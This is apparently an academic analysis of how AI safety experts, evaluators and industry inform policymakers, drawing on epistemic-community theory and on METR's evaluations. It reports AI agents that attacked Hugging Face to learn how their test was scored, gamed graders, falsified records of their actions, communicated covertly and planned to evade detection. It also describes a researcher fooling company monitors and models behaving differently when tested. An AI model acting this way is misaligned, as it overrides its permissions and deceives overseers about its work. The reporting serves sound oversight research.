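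The issue has to be both uncertain and politically salient, and this one clearly is. The Hugging Face incident led to a Senate hearing within three months, and no one at that hearing could say with confidence what AI systems would be able to do in two years.

Experts also need access to decision-makers and an understanding of what those decision-makers want. Safety researchers have had a good deal of access to legislators and European officials, but perhaps not where it matters most. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, describes how CeSIA, a French AI safety centre he co-founded, has worked privately with French ministerial offices and international bodies. He also says the US administration has been hostile to AI governance at the United Nations, and that American opposition has been the main obstacle in several international forums.

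Cross's next condition, policy field coherence, requires respected quantitative data, an issue that involves technical systems, and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions. AI safety meets this condition only in part. Evaluators can measure what AI agents do in tests, and proposals such as incident reporting resemble what regulators already do in other industries. But no one has data on how often a loss of control would lead to a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has occurred. Belfield saw a similar gap in the campaign against autonomous weapons, which had no figures on the humanitarian harm of weapons that armies had not yet used.

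The existing data have had little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Navaie coded this pilot sample alone, and it is small enough that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28%. The finding still bears on Haas's distinction between experts and interest groups, because a community can only revise its views in response to contrary evidence if someone is looking for that evidence.

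Experts also have more influence when policymaking is at an early stage or in a technical phase. Belfield predicted that the terms of debate would harden and that AI would become entangled with wider politics. This has largely happened in Congress. But in Europe and California, officials already have a law and now need test methods and auditing standards, which is technical work. Timing therefore favours experts more in implementing existing laws than in shaping new federal legislation.

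Finally, the experts must be credible and form a more cohesive and confident coalition than their competitors. This is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on who counts as a competitor. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies the present harms of AI, said of the safety camp in 2023, "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology." Safety researchers were cohesive compared with her own loose alliance, but they look divided next to an industry that wants fewer rules. Some of them would accept modest reporting duties, while others want to stop development altogether.

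Conditions like these can't predict much by themselves. Neither Cross, in listing them, nor Belfield, in applying them, says how many must hold, or what happens when experts have access to one government but not another. Haas's contributors used the better method of comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not.

### How the community formed and what it shares

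The cohesion that may help safety researchers could come partly from how people enter the field and how its ideas spread. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines both in four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

They describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about doing the most good, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers on the same forums that prompted the career choice, and the student's friends, employer and reading all come from one network.

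Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. These include effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and its ideas keep reaching officials because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this culture before they can evaluate those claims.

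Money helped the community grow. Ahmed and colleagues point to the Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022. The fund collapsed with his company later that year, but the community survived.

A study of this kind can show how people come to share beliefs, but not that the beliefs are wrong or that any official changed a decision because of them. Studying forums and prize competitions is also likely to favour the most committed members, and could easily miss a researcher at a developer who never visits the forums. Because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities aside, their study can't establish whether researchers who work on AI's present harms are less close-knit. They also use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, to mean a group with clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Haas would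 also ask whether officials and society recognise the group's expertise.

Uniformity of view affects how much an official should learn from experts who agree. Suppose that each expert's estimate of a risk has an error with a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If each expert's error has a variance of 1, averaging the judgments of ten experts with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.1. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, because they read the same papers and argue on the same forums, averaging reduces it only to 0.55. That is slightly worse than the average of two independent experts, and adding more experts with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 0.5. Agreement within a cohesive community can therefore be less informative, even though cohesion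 makes the community persuasive.

The close network does have advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. They left behind some of academia's problems, and perhaps some of its strengths.

### The International AI Safety Report

An official who wants a broader view than one network can offer may turn to an expert assessment, which collects the research on a question and summarises it for governments. The best known in this field is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

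About 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. For the first, about 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent writers have the final say over the content.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and where experts disagree, it sets out the range of opinion. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but very different opinions on how likely AI systems were to do so within the next several years. It also left open whether AI progress would be slow or extremely rapid.

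Recording disagreement this way makes the report more credible, since people with different leanings have to accept the same text. But it also lets ministers quote either the passage on those who expect a loss of control or the one on those who find it implausible, depending on whether they want strict rules.

Ministers at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 welcomed an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in their joint statement, and California's expert panel cited the first full edition in 2025. Neither reference shows that the report changed a decision. It mostly summarises publicly available research, so it gives officials little information they could not have found elsewhere.

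The report's value to officials may be political cover. Charbel-Raphael says that in his memos he often tells officials they can safely say something, or support a measure, because another official document already uses the same framing. A sentence in a report that dozens of governments helped to set up is useful in this way, even when the official has known the fact for years. By this account, whoever chooses the report's writers has a good deal of influence, and Charbel-Raphael lists the choice of its chairs and authors among the decisions that the public never sees.

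### Fellows, advisers and officials

Haas expected experts to gain lasting influence by taking posts in government. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. A congressional office that can't afford an AI specialist can host one for a year or more at no cost.

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were in these placements. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority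 leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

Critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy's funding of the fellows was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. Raji argued that only the largest companies could cope with a licensing regime, so fellows who promoted licensing might entrench those companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests.

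Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. He said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also rejected the argument about licensing, arguing that rules that apply only to the most advanced systems would burden rich companies and spare their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

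The documents partly support both sides. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which fits poorly with the claim that beliefs played no role. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, the fellows could hold fairly similar views, because people who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to apply.

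The article does not establish that a fellow changed the text of a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had mostly worked on a law about semiconductors and research. The committee later hired that fellow full-time, a small example of the process Haas described.

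Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few staff with technical expertise. That fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour, since a fellow's salary is a direct subsidy to an office. But a fellow also explains the subject to the senator, and whoever first explains a new subject can shape what the senator wants. This makes it hard to tell whether a fellow is helping the senator pursue existing goals or changing those goals.

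Later events suggest the network's power was limited. Nearly three years after Politico's article, Congress had passed neither the licensing plan nor any other binding law on frontier AI. In September 2026, Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing with Blumenthal, was arguing for developer liability. If the fellows were meant to secure a licensing regime, they failed, though they may have influenced smaller matters, such as whom committees invited to testify.

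People also move into government permanently, or back and forth. Jason Matheny founded a technology think tank at Georgetown University with money from Open Philanthropy, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then ran RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. Jeff Alstott worked with him at the White House and also moved to RAND. In 2023, Alstott sent around a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his own fear of AI. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, but it said funders could not influence its findings.

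A post in government can lose its value quickly. In April 2024, the US government put Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, in charge of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. The following year, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Charbel-Raphael concedes that access to the executive branch is fragile because it depends on who holds office and may disappear after an election.

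He still prefers it to lobbying parliament, at least in France, where two or three people in the executive may decide most questions about AI. An adviser who arrives with urgent warnings may get only one meeting. He recommends being useful first, for instance by writing a short note on whatever the official is working on that month. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's main concern. For example, a UNESCO working group's draft report on limits that AI should never cross covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave. CeSIA wrote the missing section, and the group included it.

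This is Charbel-Raphael's own account, and outsiders can't easily check private memos. He doesn't claim credit for the larger successes he lists, and says CeSIA was absent from most of those discussions. If his UNESCO example is accurate, an expert group changed an official text through trust, good timing and a willingness to do the drafting. The concerns CeSIA added were already public.

### Whether safety researchers agree enough

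One objection is that Haas's theory should not apply to AI experts, because they disagree with each other. The oldest dispute is between those who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and those who study possible catastrophes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped to write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the concern about catastrophes was speculative science fiction. He also feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once. In a related criticism, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues that regulators should look less at the worst imaginable outcome and more at how people and institutions use AI.

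The two camps differ over evidence as well as priorities. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the camps may tolerate different amounts of scientific uncertainty before they want action, and may disagree about whether the failures of present systems are small-scale versions of what more advanced systems would do. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on a survey of 93 experts and interviews with 17, found disagreement over whether research with human participants belongs in the field, and attributed it largely to incompatible ideas about knowledge and unfamiliarity with such methods. Haas includes shared standards of proof among the four features of an epistemic community, so the two camps together do not form one in his sense.

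Stix and Maas warn that officials may come to treat a divided community as a set of interest groups. They give the example of nanotechnology, where a public argument between two leading scientists in 2003 entrenched a crude picture of the field and made it miss a chance to promote responsible development.

But a community may need less agreement than the objection assumes. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the American experts whose ideas led to arms control with the Soviet Union, including the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. He found that they were several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their intellectual and political rivals. Stix and Maas recommend something similar for AI, which they call an incompletely theorised agreement, a term from constitutional law for when people support the same measure without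 settling why.

Groups that disagree about which AI risks matter most sometimes work together. In September 2023, Public Citizen helped organise a congressional briefing on civil rights and the harms of existing AI, to offset the influence of groups concerned with catastrophe. Three years later, it signed the September letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. Officials who received the letter could consider it without deciding which camp was right about the future.

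Researchers who disagree about the speed of AI progress have also found points of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI may soon do all AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. In late 2025, the two sides published a joint list of points they agreed on, including that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.

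These agreements cover fairly modest measures. People who expect slow progress can support incident reports because they will reveal everyday faults, while those who expect rapid progress can support them because they may give early warning of a disaster. But whether licensing or a moratorium is justified depends on how soon and how likely a catastrophe is. Experts remain divided on those questions, so Haas would expect the outcome to depend on politics.

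## What external evaluators find out that officials could not learn elsewhere

Experts who disagree about the future of AI can still accept the same measurement if someone is able to make it. Anyone with an account can test a public product, but outsiders need the developer's consent to examine unreleased models and company records, which gives the developer some control over what they learn.

### Testing products without permission

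In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by sex and skin tone, and ran them through each program as a customer would. The programs' overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but the rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

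Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) to see how the companies had responded. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that public criticism made the named companies act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too.

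The effect on policy is harder to establish. In May 2019, San Francisco stopped city departments from using face recognition. The ordinance mentions racial injustice and constant government monitoring but does not cite the audit, although people often credit this research for the decision. The audit also tested how programs classify faces, which is a different task from identifying a suspect. Buolamwini presented her results to a House committee that month, but no general federal law on face recognition followed.

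The companies could have run this test themselves, and so could the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that had tested face recognition software for years. *Gender Shades* provided new information because no one else had looked for it. The institute published its own study of demographic differences in December 2019, nearly two years later, and may have done so partly because of the paper.

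### How an evaluation with the developer's consent works

An evaluator that wants to examine an unreleased model first has to agree terms with its developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers worry about their privacy and security, while evaluators need to keep their test sets secret. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

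The two sides also have to agree on how long the work will take. Some evaluators get no access before a model's release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. In a few days, an evaluator can do little more than run tests it already has. With more time, it can design tests for that model, fix their faults and rerun them.

What an evaluator learns also depends on which questions the agreement covers. If it covers whether a model can break into a computer network, the evaluator may learn nothing about whether the company would notice its own model doing so. When the final report doesn't mention a problem, readers need to know whether the evaluator looked for it.

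The evaluator then runs its tests, which are harder to run on AI agents than on chatbots. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a full system, and then to several agents working together, adds more reasons for the results to vary.

The developer usually reviews the text before publication. It can correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, but it can also remove things that are merely embarrassing. The four developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the pilot report on AI agents inside those companies, could not veto the text but could redact their own appendices. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by Secure AI Now, says they could also have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing that they had taken part.

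Officials often learn of an evaluation's findings from somebody other than the evaluator. Secure AI Now, for example, used METR's findings in its campaign newsletter to argue that Congress should make such assessments compulsory. Findings may be out of date by the time they reach officials. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

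### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the system responds to the questions an ordinary customer could ask | Earlier versions, internal test results, and abilities that filters conceal |
| Early model | The same things before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Effects of changes made after the test |
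| Model internals | Which internal processes produce a response, and what the model can do after further training | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the company's claims match its logs, decisions and employees' accounts | Anything the company did not record or does not hand over |

Black-box testing examines a model only through its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Stephen Casper and his co-authors argued that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which describes Apollo's part in that work, explains that white-box techniques look inside the model to find out why it behaved as it did. Casper and his co-authors also recommended giving auditors access to related material, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

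Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 10,000. An evaluator who sends 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can search for the prompts most likely to cause a given failure, instead of relying on chance to find them.

Black-box tests are also becoming less useful because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in a test and differently after release. Adding prompts would not solve this, since they would also be part of a test. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access to models. It would benefit from that access, but this does not weaken its argument.

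Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much they rely on the company's word. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about one system. At the next level, they see more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. The highest level would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

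Even with full access, an outsider will seldom know a model better than the people who built it. Apollo Research concedes that developers have more context about their own training runs than an outside team could feasibly acquire. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that internal teams know their systems deeply, and says outsiders bring specialist skills and independent methods. By these accounts, much of an evaluator's contribution is credibility. An evaluator can examine secret material and publish only its conclusion, so that officials need not take the developer's word.

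The developer nearly always has the same facts as an evaluator with inside access. Under the four-part test for exclusive information, those facts still count as exclusive if the developer would not have released them in time, or if no official would have believed the developer.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR's best-known measurement needs relatively little access. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

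P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the system's time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how sharply its success rate drops as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system completes 73% of tasks that take a person 30 minutes and 27% of those that take two hours. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for tasks that take a person up to about 23 minutes.

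The economist Samuel Hammond told a House subcommittee that METR had found that the length of tasks AI agents could perform doubled every four to seven months. The subcommittee's summary, published as EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, repeats his figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model. It misspells METR as "Meter" and omits that the figure is the length of task GPT-5 could complete with a 50% success rate.

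In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a revised set of tasks and raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by more than half, to 214 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. Officials who write a threshold into law need a specific value, but the rapid growth is better established than any single value.

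Developers could measure METR's time horizon for their own models, and a government institute with enough staff could do so for any public model. METR's advantages are its records of how long people take to complete the tasks, which are slow and expensive to collect, and its use of one method on many companies' models over several years. The UK AI Security Institute used METR's work in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.

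The House summary shows that officials took METR's result seriously enough to repeat it, but not that the result changed a decision. No document has surfaced in which an official changed a rule because of a time horizon. The summary even uses the figure to support a policy that many safety researchers would dislike, since its headline says that the United States must advance AI to dominate the technology race. Evidence that AI is improving quickly can persuade officials to speed up its development as well as to regulate it.

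### The Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report required much more access. The four developers let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used AI agents. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR divided its assessment into three questions, including what agents could do and what they might attempt. For the former, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. For the latter, it collected incidents from public reports, its own tests and companies' private reports, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Secure AI Now notes that 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

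The last question was whether the companies would catch a misbehaving agent. A METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic as an embedded assessor, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, much as they can read an AI agent's written reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

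METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if people made a determined effort to shut it down. It also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

This is probably the best example in METR's publications of information that officials could not have found elsewhere. Each company knew about its own agents, and employees could have leaked some of the information, but no company had inside access to the other three. Officials would have needed similar access to make the same comparison. The finding was also clearly relevant to policy. Secure AI Now observed that nearly every AI bill in Congress concerned tests before public release, whereas METR had found risks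 in models that companies were already using internally.

Even so, no official document that relies on the Frontier Risk Report has surfaced from the two months between its publication and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. Congressional staff may have read it without saying so. Six members of the House proposed a bill to require independent security audits only days after the disclosure, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Lieu's office. Legislators rarely write a bill in a few days, so work on it may have begun earlier, perhaps with METR's findings in mind. However, the public evidence suggests that they proposed it when they did because of the incident.

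### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on cybersecurity test tasks. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and METR agreed that METR would investigate the incident, limited to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the other one, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

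The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and they compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search tends to miss agents that were present but did not attack. After the investigators noted the gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set, found by a simple search for any agent that had used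 the main message board.

The evaluators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The investigators found that around 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and had started looking for ways to trick the automated scoring. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions.

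METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. This was the most important correction to early accounts, which relied on what the companies had disclosed and held that the agents were trying to steal the answers. A developer that believed those accounts might simply guard its answers more carefully. METR's finding suggests that secrecy alone would not solve the problem, because agents trying to raise their score will look for weaknesses in whatever produces it.

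METR disclosed several limits on its evidence. It could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down, and it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but had to rely on the company's assurance that it had not. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR stated that every removal important to the conclusions is identified in the report.

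There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR thought its analysis agents might have judged the attackers too charitably. It also could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

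Several other organisations had some of the information about the incident. OpenAI had the original records and had hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face had published its own timeline of the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already made many details public before its 37-page report and METR's 91-page report appeared on the same day. However, OpenAI's analysis drew partly on METR's work, and the company might have disclosed less if it had not known that outsiders were about to publish.

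#### Who relied on the findings

Unlike the Frontier Risk Report, the investigation soon appeared in official correspondence. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI before and after METR published its findings, so his letters can be compared.

The earlier letter from Representative Casar's office, issued on 10 August, relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and said that the models had searched for the test answers. By 2 September, Casar (2026) could write that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated, that about 700 had attacked, and that agents had faked records of their actions. He concluded that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested.

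Casar also used what METR had been unable to examine. He complained that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for publishing the logs. He pointed out that the agreed dates excluded both the message boards in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and that METR itself had left open whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. An evaluator's list of what it could not check can evidently show officials what to ask for.

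A week later, Blumenthal (2026) cited METR's report for evidence that the agents had worried about being caught and planned to evade detection. But his most serious new allegation came from other researchers, who apparently had no special access. They had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The senator asked why OpenAI had not disclosed this, and whether it had given METR the relevant data. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents had been happening for a while. In this case, people searching the public internet and an OpenAI employee revealed things that the authorised investigation had not covered.

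Josh Hawley, the chairman of the Senate subcommittee, opened a formal inquiry the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was responding to OpenAI's internal investigation and criticised the company for redacting important details.

METR's findings were therefore partly new, and officials trusted them enough to rely on them in signed letters. The findings changed the questions that Casar and Blumenthal asked, but there is much less evidence that they changed anyone's view of what the law should be. Casar was already demanding the logs in August, and Blumenthal presented the findings as support for mandatory audits under his own bill. The House bill on independent audits also came before METR's report.

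Some of what evaluators tell officials comes from published sources. In his account of testifying to Hawley's subcommittee, Hobbhahn cites an estimate that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research, a figure Anthropic had published itself. The senators could have found it without him, though they might not have known to look for it.

Evaluators have since gained more access. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses. Investigators in July had not been allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so this work filled part of the gap.

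### When a government does its own testing

A government can also employ its own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and reports to ministers, who can ask it follow-up questions without waiting for a public report. The institute can also work with classified information, which an independent non-profit would usually lack. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

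UK AISI's work overlaps with METR's. The institute recommends testing throughout a model's life, for example when the model exceeds the best previous results during training, or when a developer gives it new tools after release. METR similarly argues for assessing companies regularly instead of testing once before each launch. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI also disclosed that AI agents had behaved in unauthorised ways during its own cybersecurity tests. Casar cited that disclosure in his first letter, more than two weeks before METR published its investigation.

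This overlap makes an outside evaluator's report less useful to a British minister. The report may still add something, because the institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and no British law compels them to hand over unreleased models or internal records. METR is not fully separate from the institute, which provides some of its funding.

Most governments are in a weaker position. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. In each, the institutes that led the test also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led a 2025 test of AI agents, for which Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. No published record shows Kenya running a model itself, though it may have been able to. Its officials received results from tests that other governments controlled.

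The US government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it belongs to the executive branch and senators do not direct its work. A Senate committee that distrusts both the company and the administration has few other sources of information, so METR's findings may be more useful to it than to a British minister.

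## What companies and their critics tell officials

Evaluators supply only a small part of what officials hear about AI. Companies, trade associations, universities and civil society groups also send officials written comments, testify at hearings and meet with them in private. Long-standing theories predict that industry will have the most influence, because it organises more easily than the public and knows more than officials do.

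### Why industry might win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $100 million a year and bring 100 million people benefits worth $10 each. The benefits would total $1 billion and the costs $500 million, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that a $5 million campaign on either side would shift the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. A single developer would pay for the campaign against the rule, because the campaign would save that developer $10 million on average. A campaign in favour would be worth $1 on average to each citizen and would cost each of them only five cents. But a citizen who keeps the five cents gets the same benefit as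 long as others pay, so the campaign may never raise the money.

Callander reads Olson as saying that the strength of the interest groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do. An industry's strength depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, where those voters live, how much the public likes it, and how much money it has. AI developers have a great deal of money but few employees compared with industries such as carmaking.

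Groups like Encode AI, which work for a benefit that everyone would share, are consistent with Olson's argument because he allowed for cases in which one member of a large group cares enough to pay for everybody else. Large donors such as Coefficient Giving do this for AI safety, so the strength of the groups they fund is weak evidence of how many people agree with those groups.

George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep out new competitors. This is the classic form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve it instead of the public. Deborah Raji makes a version of Stigler's argument when she objects that only the largest companies could cope with licences for advanced AI.

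In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different route to influence, which she called information capture. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before it decides, so participants have good reason to send in everything they have. If an industry's lawyers file 2,000 pages of technical material, a civil society group with one analyst who reads 100 pages a day needs 20 working days to read it. The group may give up, and the agency then hears only from industry on the technical points. Industry gains influence even if officials learn nothing useful from the 2,000 pages.

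Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned in 2013 that a rule may match what an industry wanted even if no capture occurred. If developers ask for 15 days to report an incident and the law gives them 15 days, the legislators may have given in, or they may have learned that a proper investigation takes about two weeks. Drawing partly on Carpenter's work, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The first condition is hard to apply to AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what the public interest required of AI regulation, the experts named 14 different goals.

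### Who supplies evidence in written comments

Federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive, so researchers can check who sends them evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did this for AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They searched the US government's official register and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or one request for information. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

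These dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns, files without readable text, and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. (One of their tables lists all 2,664 comments but only 26 dockets, so the comments may come from fewer dockets than the headline figure suggests.)

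Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then extracted the citations. Tran and colleagues checked it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did contain one. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters by type.

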